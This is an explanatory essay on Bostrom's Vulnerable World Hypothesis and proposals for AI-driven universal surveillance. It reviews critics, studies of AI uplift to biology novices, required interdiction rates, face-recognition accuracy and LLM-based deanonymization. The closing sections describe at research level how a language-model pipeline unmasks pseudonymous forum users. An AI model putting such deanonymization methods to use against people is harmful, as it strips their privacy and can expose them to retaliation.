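# Could AI Surveillance Reliably Stop Individuals from Causing Catastrophes, and What Would the Surveillance Itself Risk?

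## What is the proposal, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Universal monitoring means the continuous observation of nearly everyone in a population, with machines interpreting what the sensors record. Some writers on catastrophic risk have argued that humanity may one day need it. They worry about individual misuse, in which one person or a small group uses a technology to cause serious harm, and especially that some future technology could let such people kill millions. Punishment would come too late to prevent this. They hope that a capable AI with enough cameras, microphones and other sensors could detect a dangerous project early enough for the authorities to intervene. Finding and stopping a harmful act while someone is still preparing it is called preventive policing. Police forces already do some of this with informants and wiretaps, but none has the staff to watch everyone,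 whereas software could do most of the watching.

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out the argument at length in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Many people had raised the basic idea before, but the scientist Michael Nielsen writes in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that he knows of no earlier in-depth analysis.

### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial technologies and grey ones are mixed blessings or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one so far, which he attributes to luck, because people can't tell a ball's colour before they draw it or put it back afterwards.

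Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history he calls "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Later work showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only nine states have nuclear weapons today. In Bostrom's scenario, a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass would have been enough. Szilard could not have warned his colleagues without spreading the secret. If he and Einstein had persuaded President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories, the physicists who lost their jobs would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Scientists abroad would have discovered the method independently, and confiscating all the glass would have been hopeless. In his optimistic version, Bostrom expects that many cities would have been destroyed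 and that the survivors would have lived under informant networks, police raids and constant digital monitoring. In his pessimistic version, law and order collapse altogether.

Real physics turned out otherwise, but nobody could have known that before doing the physics. Nielsen makes the same point with an imaginary planet whose air is carbon dioxide and whose sands are magnesium grains under a thin inert coating. Fire would be almost unknown there, but once the inhabitants had learned enough chemistry, one of them could set the whole surface alight. Nielsen has checked the chemistry only roughly, but that is enough to illustrate how a world can be vulnerable for a long time without anyone suspecting it.

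The vulnerable world hypothesis is Bostrom's claim that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has by then moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is his term for the present state of affairs, which he describes by three features. First, states have limited capacity for preventive policing, so they cannot reliably prevent even those crimes that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose. Second, the world has limited capacity for global governance, so it cannot reliably solve coordination problems between states when their vital security interests conflict. Third, human motives vary widely. Most people and governments pursue fairly ordinary interests, but a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would cause mass destruction even if doing so greatly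 harmed them too. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom sorts black balls into types, and the case for universal monitoring rests mostly on Type-1, where destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The more destructive a technology is, the less easy it has to be to use for the world to be vulnerable. If anyone could build a thermonuclear bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, the world would be vulnerable because hundreds of people acting separately would each destroy a city. If a bomb took five semi-skilled people a year, most cities might survive. But if the same five people could make a pathogen that can kill billions from a single release, the world would be vulnerable again,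 since one success would be enough.

The argument assumes only that in a large enough population, somebody will want to commit almost any terrible act, whether the motive is ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would be willing to commit such an act despite any threat of punishment.

Bostrom's other types of vulnerability involve incentives and accidents. For example, a weapon might reward whichever state strikes first, or pollution might benefit each polluter but ruin everyone collectively. Watching individuals helps much less with these types, and Bostrom thinks stronger domestic surveillance could even worsen rivalry between states.

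### Why the argument arrives at surveillance

Bostrom arrives at surveillance by ruling out the alternatives. He dismisses a general halt to technology as unrealistic and says that achieving one would itself be a catastrophe. Secrecy fails because other people rediscover what was hidden. Controlling materials works well if they are rare, but is useless if they are as common as glass and batteries. Deterrence does not stop people who accept their own destruction.

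Shrinking the apocalyptic residual sounds more promising, but Bostrom guesses that halving it would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how destructive the technology would be, so devastation could take anywhere from one willing attacker to many thousands. Halving the number of willing attackers would make a difference only in a narrow band of those cases. In a reply to Bostrom, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes shrinking the residual through deradicalization, along with a map showing in advance where the dangerous technologies lie.

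The remaining option for Type-1 is to catch people while they are preparing. The protection would have to cover every country, so Bostrom pairs preventive policing with global governance strong enough to make unwilling states monitor their citizens. He would still begin with partial measures, such as closer oversight of biotechnology, but he thinks they protect against only some scenarios and perhaps only for a while.

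### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom sketches a system he calls the "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive surveillance might look like. The name comes from the panopticon, a circular prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the late eighteenth century. An inspector at the centre could see into every cell, but prisoners could not tell whether he was looking. Bentham's design reduced the need for actual watching because prisoners who might be under observation would behave. A system aimed at the apocalyptic residual has to actually watch people, because deterrence may not stop them.

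In Bostrom's version, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. He chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of the other uses such a system could have. The tag has cameras and microphones pointing in several directions and continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. People may take it off only in places with adequate sensors of their own, which in his scenario include most indoor spaces and vehicles.

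AI software analyzes each feed as it arrives, using hand movements, nearby objects and other cues to classify what the wearer is doing. Nearly all of the monitoring involves no human. When the software detects suspicious activity, it relays the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", an office complex staffed around the clock, where a "freedom officer" watches the video on several screens and listens through headphones.

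The officer then chooses a response, and most of the options are mild. The officer can speak to the wearer through the tag, ask for an explanation or request a better view. If that does not settle the matter, an inspector, a police rapid response unit or a drone can go and look. Arrest or some other penalty is reserved for the small fraction of wearers who carry on after repeated warnings.

The design includes protections for the people under observation. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and name tags until investigators need them. AI and human overseers monitor the officers. In a footnote, Bostrom suggests that a hundred randomly chosen citizens could do the first human review instead. They would see an anonymized feed and vote on whether it warrants a closer look, and if at least 10 per cent thought so, the authorities would receive the version with identities.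 Another footnote describes a version in which only people on a list of "heightened concern" wear the tag. That would no longer be universal monitoring, and it would not detect a plotter who wasn't on the list.

Bostrom offers these details only as illustrations. Glasses could replace the necklace, for example. Encrypting messages would not defeat the system, since the cameras would see what people type and read. He also thinks falling prices may soon make the system affordable.

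Bostrom does not specify what counts as suspicious, how often the software gets it wrong, or how long the recordings are kept. The graded response also seems better suited to a confused hobbyist than to the person the system is meant to catch, who has no reason to stop when asked to through the necklace.

### What Bostrom claims, and the argument over it

Readers have disagreed about whether this amounts to a recommendation. Bostrom treats the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His central claim is that if the hypothesis is true, a general ability to protect civilization would require far stronger preventive policing and global governance. He concludes that there is a *pro tanto* reason for both, meaning a reason that others may outweigh, and that its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that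 the hypothesis is true. He names some opposing considerations, including the risk of helping despots, and declines to judge the balance.

The reason he does give supports having an extremely reliable capacity to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, but it does not directly support surveillance for other purposes.

However, two of Bostrom's claims go further than the modest framing suggests. First, he thinks it plausible that a state using today's technology "to the fullest extent" could already deal with a considerable part of the Type-1 range. He offers little evidence for this, though a good deal of his argument depends on it. Second, a dangerous discovery might become public and usable within days, while a monitoring system would take years to build. Since waiting for the threat to appear could mean acting too late, he considers building the system in advance and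 leaving most of it switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it carries a risk even if nobody ever intends to activate it.

The public dispute began with Bostrom's on-stage conversation at the TED conference in Vancouver in April 2019, *How civilization could destroy itself* (Bostrom 2019). Business Insider reported him as saying that global mass surveillance was one of the only ways for humanity to save itself. Futurism made the much weaker claim that he "seems to think" being watched is a better option than the end of civilization. The Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, in *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, reported that he argued in favour of mass surveillance, then printed his reply that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". Cherwell also wrote that the system would look for signs of a black ball "idea",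 whereas in the paper it looks for suspicious activity.

The transcript on the subtitling site Amara mostly supports Bostrom. He said that stopping people in real time would require monitoring everybody all the time, and he presented the freedom tag partly as a joke. But he immediately raised the "huge problems and risks" and returned to them unprompted, saying he was only pointing out that such measures might be the only way to survive a black ball. On stage, he most plainly endorsed a much smaller policy, which was to keep DNA synthesis machines at a handful of sites instead of in every laboratory.

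A stronger version of the complaint is about how people will use the argument, whatever Bostrom intended. In *Democratising Risk*, a critique of how scholars study human extinction, Cremer and Kemp (2021) treated the paper as a case for extreme surveillance that an authoritarian state could co-opt. Maxwell Tabarrok, another critic, finds it unclear whether Bostrom is recommending surveillance, and points to the "Policy Implications" box at the top of the paper, which states that a general defence against easy mass destruction would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". *How vulnerable is the world?*, a popular essay by Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe from 2021, gave critics more material. It again offered no judgment on the balance of arguments, but its last sentence advises readers with influence over policing or global governance to consider that fundamental changes might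 be the only way to make civilization safe. Van der Merwe has since pointed out that Bostrom's paper calls for global governance as well as surveillance, which critics sometimes leave out.

Bostrom doesn't recommend building the panopticon in either the paper or the talk, as his defenders correctly point out. But his critics have a fair point about emphasis. In the paper, which appeared in a policy journal, he devotes pages to why the capacity for such surveillance might be necessary and about a paragraph to how it could go wrong.

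### Other versions of the idea

Benjamin Wittes and Gabriella Blum had discussed some of the same issues in *The Future of Violence* (2015). They describe how drones, computer networks and biotechnology give more and more private actors the means to attack, and ask how that affects the state's job of keeping people safe.

Other proposals come from fear of AI itself. In 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked whether humanity should build a global "AI Nanny" to delay superintelligence until people understood it better. Alexey Turchin, in *Narrow AI Nanny*, objects that Goertzel's nanny would itself be superintelligent and so hard to control. He proposes using narrow AI instead, software that lacks general intelligence and gets its power from enormous quantities of data. In his scenario, the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower uses this software to gain a decisive advantage and take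 over the world, then sets up an "AI Police" to find unauthorized AI research and biological and nuclear threats. This plan starts with a conquest, whereas Bostrom's panopticon could at least in principle come about by democratic consent. Turchin describes the AI Police as doing what intelligence agencies do now, but without blind spots, though he worries that a centralized system would have one at its own centre. He says he does not recommend the plan, but he calls it "dangerous but realistic" and suggests that it could be the only chance of stopping a hostile superintelligence.

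### Observing, recognising and stopping

A monitoring system can make two kinds of error. It can fail to flag a real plot, which is a miss, or flag an innocent person or act, which is a false alarm. For any given quality of software, reducing one kind of error increases the other. If the designers let the system flag people on weaker evidence, it will miss fewer plots but flag more innocent people.

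The number of plotters that surveillance could acceptably miss depends on the weapon. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, one missed plotter could destroy a city without ending civilization. If a pathogen could kill billions, Bostrom and van der Merwe write, even one person evading the network would be "completely unacceptable". That standard pushes designers towards flagging people on very little evidence. Bostrom predicts that after the loss of a few great cities, frightened voters would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter, but he doubts that the political will would exist without such a disaster first.

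Bostrom says that feasibility depends on how observable the dangerous actions are, whether they can be distinguished from behaviour that society wants to allow, and how long the technology takes to use. These questions correspond to three stages, and the proposal can fail at any of them. First, the system's sensors must pick up some trace of the project. Then the system must recognise that trace as part of a plot, even though many harmless people may be doing things that look similar. Finally, somebody has to stop the plot. This last step, usually called interdiction, can fail even when the first two have worked perfectly. A weapon that takes five people a year to build may leave months for questions and inspectors. If it takes one person an afternoon, an officer's first request for an explanation could use up much of the available time.

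## Does the danger justify watching everyone?

The case for universal monitoring rests on an argument in four steps:

1. Technology will make some means of mass destruction cheap and easy enough for individuals or small groups to use.
2. Some people would then use it whatever the punishment.
3. Governments will not be able to keep the necessary materials and knowledge away from those people.
4. So only interdiction can prevent devastation, and the monitoring has to cover everyone, because nobody knows in advance who the plotters are.

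Bostrom says mass destruction could become easy, but he does not predict that it will. He finds it plausible that the other steps in the argument would follow if it did. The evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others.

### Will mass destruction become cheap?

Nielsen uses "recipes for ruin" to mean simple, easily executed procedures that would be immensely destructive and almost impossible to govern. He thinks many disputes about catastrophic risk depend on whether such recipes exist. The optimistic position, which he calls the "Friendly World Hypothesis", is that humanity is extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make its own extinction nearly inevitable, even under present institutions. Nielsen believed this for most of his life but now doubts it. Nobody can test either position in the usual way, because both concern every technology people might ever invent.

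Nuclear weapons offer some support to both optimists and pessimists. Nielsen estimates that one American thermonuclear bomb cost about $8,000 per kilotonne of explosive yield, including its development, so the cost of the energy is not what keeps such weapons rare. The weapons designer Ted Taylor believed that anyone who already had the plutonium could easily build a crude bomb capable of knocking down a skyscraper. But nobody knows an easy way to make plutonium, and governments control what exists. Optimists can point out that this barrier has held since 1945, while pessimists can answer that it is an accident of physics and that the next technology may have no similar barrier.

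Nielsen also observes that a technology's danger depends on the conditions around it. Fire is much less of a threat in a city with fire-retardant materials and a fire brigade, and a pathogen is less dangerous to people who already have some immunity. With better vaccines or protective equipment, a pathogen that would be devastating today might do little harm. Bostrom allows for this, but he defines a Type-1 vulnerability as one where devastation is extremely likely under present conditions. A critic who expects vaccines to work is therefore disputing whether such a vulnerability will arise, not what to do if it does.

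In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a national security policy proposal, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that defences would keep up with attacks. A cure takes longer to develop than a pathogen takes to spread. Power and water systems often run old software that their operators cannot easily repair, and an attacker needs to find only one flaw. These are good reasons to expect attackers to have an advantage in both fields, but they do not show that almost anyone will become able to carry out an attack.

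### Does AI already make individuals more dangerous?

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI could guide a person with little training through work that once needed specialists. They note that some systems without safeguards already outperform experts on written virology tests. But there is a large gap between passing a written test and building a working weapon, and several groups have tried to measure it.

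Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its known genetic sequence. All of them could search the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of the time, without the usual safety filters. Four people (5.2 per cent) in the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6 per cent) in the internet-only group.

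So few participants finished that the trial could have missed a real benefit. The researchers pooled the results across tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have lowered the success rate somewhat or more than doubled it. The AI users also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Both groups still rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

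Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that one cause of the result was the models' frequent wrong advice, including at a planning stage that needed only a computer. Another explanation was that beginners lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes only from doing laboratory work. Among participants who finished the planning stage with a workable plan, as many as 41 per cent may have succeeded at the practical step that followed. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so the 2025 trial is weak evidence about what a beginner could do with the models available now.

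AI already helps beginners a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not using them as effectively as they could have.

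Researchers disagree about how much the difficulty of laboratory work still protects against biological misuse. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills, so inexperience is a weak safeguard. But current models still have trouble directing a research project. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a test by the company Gamow Labs, gave AI agents the records from 20 real research decisions and asked them what to do next. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the grading criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the agents had relevant knowledge they were failing to apply. Their poor results offer some reassurance, though supplying such a hint may not be very hard.

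AI may matter more for people who are already trained. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) discusses five cases in which scientists used Claude, Anthropic's AI model family, for worrying biological research. Anthropic disclosed the cases in September 2026. Claims that AI can already invent viruses look weaker. *Did AI synthesize novel viruses? …Not really* (eukaryote, 2026), a blog post, examines a well-known project on viruses that infect bacteria and argues that the project's model came closer to reproducing its training material than to creating something new. The blogger still wants such work to stop. *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, reports that quite a few scientists consider present safeguards adequate.

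AI has clearly made dangerous knowledge easier to obtain and use, and the help it gives is getting better. But none of these studies comes close to showing that an ordinary person can now build a weapon that kills millions. Nielsen thinks universal surveillance is best considered only if the vulnerable world hypothesis is very likely true and some catastrophic technology is imminent. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 justifies concern, particularly about biology, but it does not meet that standard.

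### How many people would try?

Bostrom's figure of more than one willing person in a million is a judgement. Destroying a city has never been possible in an afternoon, so nobody knows how many people would do it if it were. His closest comparison is with malicious hackers, some of whom have shut down city services for ransom, while others seem to act from ideology or curiosity. He accepts that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon, but he expects the first attack to give others the idea.

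There are too few historical cases to determine the number. Bostrom names two groups, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, that sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. As far as anyone knows, no non-state group has ever possessed a nuclear weapon. In its best-known attack, Aum released the nerve agent sarin, a chemical weapon, on the Tokyo subway in 1995. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000. The devastation Bostrom has in mind is many orders of magnitude greater.

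Mass killing may be rarer than pessimists expect because it is harder than it looks, because the people who want to do it are less competent than they seem, or because the police and intelligence services are already good at stopping them. Which explanation is right matters because cheaper technology would remove any protection that comes from difficulty, while good police work might still help. Counts of past plots also leave out people who gave up because of the work involved but would act if they had an easy weapon.

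Critics can fairly object that the argument lumps together people with very different motives. Most violent groups want things like territory or a change of government, and would gain nothing from the end of civilization. Governments can sometimes bargain with them or meet part of their demands. They can't bargain with people who want destruction for its own sake, but there are probably far fewer of these people, and they may have trouble finding skilled collaborators.

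This is a strong objection to treating every terrorist as a member of the apocalyptic residual, but it matters less for the most extreme weapons. Bostrom points out that if a single use of a weapon could devastate the world, shrinking the residual achieves nothing unless it shrinks to zero.

Surveillance itself could also increase the number. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that membership of the residual can change, and that life under totalitarian rule is one of the things that adds people to it. Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, sees Red Guards beat her father to death, comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which expanding surveillance creates a creeping totalitarianism, which radicalises more people and so increases the danger that the surveillance was meant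 to reduce.

The mechanism is believable, but a novel is not evidence of how often this happens, and Ćirković offers no data. The effect would not have to be strong to cancel the benefit of monitoring. If monitoring halved the share of plots that got through but doubled the number of plotters, as many plots would get through as before.

### Can governments contain the means?

Bostrom's most convincing argument is about secrecy. If thousands of people can each work out a dangerous idea, and each has a small chance of publishing it, then publication becomes almost certain as their number grows, even if most of them behave responsibly. AI adds another way for knowledge to spread. When a developer publishes the parameters of an open-weight model, anyone with suitable hardware can run it without the developer seeing what they do. Hendrycks and colleagues think such models increase the risk of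 misuse.

Restricting access to dangerous materials doesn't require watching everyone. Controls on plutonium have worked for decades, and Hendrycks and colleagues want similar controls on advanced AI chips and the parameters of the most capable models. They also want AI companies to detect and block malicious use, much as DNA synthesis services can screen orders for known pathogens. Bostrom himself expects that some dangerous technologies would need specialised equipment for their first few years, during which laboratories could screen the small number of people with access.

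The claim that only interdiction works is true of weapons made from things that are already everywhere, as in "easy nukes", but not of every weapon a small group might build. If a weapon still depends on a scarce material or machine, narrower measures might prevent much of the danger without anyone watching the whole population.

### What success rate would monitoring need?

Suppose the pessimists are right on every point so far. The world has about 8 billion people, so one in a million comes to 8,000. If all of them tried to cause a catastrophe and the authorities stopped 99.9 per cent, about 8 would succeed.

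If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, 8 successes are far too many, so the relevant figure is the chance that nobody succeeds. If the authorities stop each attempt with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of stopping all 8,000 is *p*^8,000. When *p* is 99.9 per cent, that chance is about 1 in 3,000. For a 90 per cent chance of no successes, *p* has to be about 99.9987 per cent, or roughly one failure in every 76,000 attempts.

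Surveillance would have far more room for error against "easy nukes". Bostrom suggests that destroying civilization with them might take a willing person in each of several hundred cities. Stopping 99 per cent of 8,000 attempts would leave about 80 successes. Losing 80 cities would be among the worst events in history, but civilization might survive, so a 99 per cent success rate could be enough to prevent its destruction.

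These figures apply if every willing person tries. Some would lose interest, fall ill or botch the attempt. The table shows how the requirement changes if fewer people make a serious attempt.

| Serious attempts | Rate needed for a 90% chance that none succeeds | Expected successes if the authorities stop 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 99.9987% | 80 |
| 80 | 99.87% | 0.8 |
| 8 | 98.7% | 0.08 |

Even if Bostrom's figure is a thousand times too high, the authorities would have to stop nearly 99 per cent of attempts. The critics who doubt that many people want a catastrophe may well be right, but that alone does not make the task achievable with ordinary policing.

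The assumption that failures are independent also matters, because plotters would face the same software and a weakness that helped one could help them all. A system might have a 99 per cent chance of catching everybody and a 1 per cent chance of a flaw that lets everybody through. It would also stop 99 per cent of attempts on average, but we can infer rather little about safety from that average alone. Against the pathogen, this system would do far better than the calculation for independent failures suggests, because there would be a 99 per cent chance of no release. Against "easy nukes", it would leave a 1 per cent chance that all 8,000 bombs go off, whereas independent failures would destroy about 80 cities and almost certainly no more than 130.

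Timing also matters. If the 8,000 attempts came evenly over fifty years, a system that stopped 99.9 per cent would let one through about every six years. That might be long enough to develop a vaccine or some other defence. An imperfect system could be worth having for the delay, even if it had almost no chance of preventing every attack forever. But the population would change over those fifty years, and new people would keep joining the residual.

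A pathogen that needs to be released only once gives the strongest reason to watch everyone, but it is also the threat that surveillance is least likely to be enough to stop.

### What would make a plot stoppable?

Whether any system could approach these rates depends on Bostrom's three conditions: how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and how much they differ from permitted conduct. "Easy nukes" would be close to the worst case, because the work might take only an afternoon and could look like a repair until the last few minutes.

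Biological work is slower. In the 2025 trial, most participants could not finish the core tasks in eight weeks, even with a laboratory provided. A long project with physical equipment gives investigators more opportunities to notice it, but the work resembles legitimate research. In *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026), a Google DeepMind researcher said that the information AI uses to make a vaccine can also be used to create a bioweapon. An observer could watch every movement in such a laboratory on camera and still be unsure of the work's purpose.

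### What if one country refuses?

Nearly perfect monitoring also has to be nearly universal. If one person in a million were a willing attacker, a country of 8 million people, a thousandth of the world's population, would contain about 8. If that country refused to take part, it could produce as many successful attacks as the rest of the world would with 99.9 per cent of its plots stopped. Plotters from elsewhere could also move there.

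Bostrom accepts this consequence. For a pathogen that could kill billions, he writes, it would be unacceptable for "even a single state" to go without continuous surveillance or some equally reliable safeguard. He compares a country that refused in the name of personal freedom, even one with an otherwise admirable government, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. The system might be affordable. Bostrom calculates that at about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world output.

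Agreement would be much harder to get. Bostrom notes that decades of obvious danger during the Cold War produced only limited nuclear disarmament, and that by the time one reluctant country joins an agreement, another may have changed its mind. He says that, as far as the hypothesis goes, one dominant superpower could in theory impose the scheme on everyone else in an emergency. This would deal with countries that refuse to join by giving one government power over all the others. For the single-release pathogen, then, the argument supports something much more drastic than a national monitoring programme, because a country that built one alone would bear the burdens of surveillance and still be exposed to plots prepared abroad.

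### Why it does little about states' own weapons

Governments hold the largest stocks of weapons, and universal monitoring would do little to reduce the risk they pose. The people who maintain a state's nuclear missiles are following its orders, so a state that monitored them would have no reason to stop them. The danger comes from the incentives that rival states face, such as the fear that the other side will strike first. A government would still face its rival's missiles even if it knew everything its own citizens were doing.

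Tighter control at home could make conflict between states worse. Bostrom observes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda. He thinks surveillance might help countries verify arms treaties, but could just as plausibly aggravate conflict unless the world also had a reliable way to settle disputes. Even a monitoring system that stopped every private plotter from making a pathogen could do nothing about a government laboratory making one under orders.

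## What can AI now observe and infer about a person?

Long before modern AI, phones, cameras and computers recorded more about people than anyone could examine. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, set out to "collect it all". Ball (2026), a journalist who worked on Edward Snowden's leaks from the agency, writes in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* that it could not analyse so much data as it came in. When it had to justify the programme to Congress, all it could show was one $8,500 donation to the Somali terrorist group al-Shabab. Similarly, London's cameras are everywhere, but hardly anyone looks at the footage, even when someone whose bicycle was stolen wants them to.

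People had some privacy in practice, whatever the law allowed, because analysts were scarce. *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy*, an opinion post, argues that AI removes much of that privacy. Police had good reason to leave most phone records unread, because an officer's time is expensive and most records have nothing to do with the case. If software can read them for a tiny fraction of the cost, police may find it worthwhile to check a hundred times as many.

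Bostrom's panopticon would need more than cheap reading, though. Sensors would have to record the relevant conduct, and software would have to link the records to the right person and then work out what that person is doing. Of these tasks, AI has advanced furthest at linking records to people.

### What do sensors pick up?

A mobile phone produces a trail of times and places. The trail identifies the phone's owner even without a name attached, because very few people go to the same places at the same times. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that four of these time-and-place points are enough to single out 95 per cent of the people in a mobile-phone dataset. It also cites the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney's finding that postcode, birth date and gender together single out 87 per cent of Americans.

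Drivers leave a similar trail through electronic toll systems and networks of cameras that read number plates, such as those operated by the company Flock. Pedestrians pass cameras that shopkeepers have put up to watch their own doorways. Each camera covers only a few metres of pavement, but a city that connected them all could follow people across most of its public space. Ordinary cameras can also measure a person's pulse, because the face reddens and pales very slightly with each heartbeat.

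Online activity is often the easiest data to collect. Ball writes that using a social media account to log in to a delivery service, even once, can link a pseudonym to a real name and perhaps a home address. He adds that US federal agencies legally buy datasets containing such links.

All of this shows much more about where people go and what they type than about what they do with their hands. A phone on a workbench can transmit its location without recording the work. Cameras are common in streets and shops but rare in kitchens, garages and sheds, where someone would probably build an "easy nuke". Bostrom's freedom tag would cover those places, but no government requires its citizens to wear anything like it.

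### How well can software recognise a face?

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known tests of face recognition. In its identification test, the software compares one photograph with a large database and proposes a match or reports none. The software can miss a person who is in the database or propose a false match for someone who isn't.

The best face recognition software now makes very few errors with good photographs. The Japanese company NEC (2026) reported an error rate of 0.06 per cent, or about 6 failures in 10,000 searches, in NIST's February test on still images of 12 million people. In August, the French company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had taken first place in the 12-million-person test. TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, rose up the rankings in September (Singal, 2026, *New NIST FRTE 1:N results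 illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality*). Rankings at the top matter less than they used to because the gaps between companies are narrowing (Singal, 2026, *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*).

False matches are measured separately. In a footnote to its 2021 results, NEC said it measured its accuracy on the 12-million-person test with the software set to return a false match in 0.3 per cent of searches for people outside the database. If the 2026 test used the same setting, a million searches for such people would produce about 3,000 false matches.

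Most of the photographs in these searches are police mugshots, taken face-on in decent light. Street footage is much worse. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), a study of how well people recognise low-resolution faces, points out that surveillance images tend to have the faults known to raise software's error rates. *GaitFace* (2026) describes "severe performance drops" when models trained on sharp pictures are used on low-resolution surveillance images.

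NIST's 2025 video test measured how often software fails to recognise people in difficult footage. It used clips of 424 people, many filmed from far away or from above, and a database of about 1,100 people with one frontal photograph of each. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025) reports that two commercial systems, set to allow false matches in 1 per cent of searches, missed 53 and 66 per cent of the people they should have found. At the same setting, FarSight, a research system that combines face, body shape and gait (the way a person walks), missed 32 per cent.

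So a commercial system could miss more than half of the people in a database of about a thousand, while NEC's system missed almost nobody in a database of 12 million. This suggests that the headline accuracy figures apply much better to passport desks than to crowds. The comparison is a little unfair, because the video test was designed to be difficult, and a camera above a shop door would do better than one on a distant tower.

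FarSight's developers also ran their own tests, in which the system missed 69 per cent of people when the face was hidden or too small to use, compared with 45 per cent when it was visible. Even without a usable face, the system placed the right person among its 20 best guesses 91 per cent of the time, so it can often produce a short list when it can't safely produce a name. That is useful to a detective with a crime to solve and time to check, but much less useful to a system that has to follow everybody automatically, because at least 19 of the 20 people on each list are wrong.

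Accuracy also varies between groups of people. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that these differences persisted in NIST's September results for the simpler task of checking whether two photographs show the same person. A system can therefore be very accurate on average and still make mistakes more often for some groups.

### Can AI identify an anonymous writer?

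Until recently, a person who wrote under a pseudonym and avoided obvious clues was fairly safe from being identified by anyone but a determined investigator. Lermen and colleagues tested whether large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, have changed this.

For their main experiment, the researchers needed pseudonymous accounts whose owners they could verify. They found 987 people whose profiles on Hacker News, a technology forum, linked to their LinkedIn pages. They used a model to strip names, links and other direct identifiers from these forum accounts, then mixed the accounts with the other active ones to make a pool of about 89,000. The task was to find a person's forum account from their LinkedIn page.

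The system first used a language model to summarise what each account revealed about its owner, such as jobs, interests and places. It then converted the summaries into lists of numbers, with similar summaries getting similar numbers, and picked the 100 candidates with the closest numbers. Next, one model chose the most likely candidate, and a stronger model compared that account with the LinkedIn page. Finally, the stronger model produced a confidence score, and the system gave no answer if the score was too low.

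At 99 per cent precision, meaning that 99 per cent of its proposed matches were right, the system correctly matched 45.1 per cent of the people, a measure called recall. An older statistical method had a recall of 0.1 per cent. Most of the improvement came from the models' reasoning about candidates. Without that stage, the same summaries and search gave a recall of only 4.4 per cent. The clues were already public, but nobody could afford to have a skilled reader go through them for every account.

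Accepting more mistakes raised recall to about 55 per cent, at 90 per cent precision. Recall fell slowly as the pool grew, from 68 per cent with 1,000 candidates to 55 per cent with 89,000. If the same trend continued, recall would be about 45 per cent with a million candidates and 27 per cent with 100 million, although the last pool is more than a thousand times larger than any the researchers tested.

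The researchers also gave an AI agent a description of a person and let it search the web. It correctly identified 226 of 338 Hacker News users at a cost of $1 to $4 each, and 90 per cent of the identifications it made were correct. Given partly redacted interviews with 33 scientists, it named 11 and appeared to be right about 9 of them.

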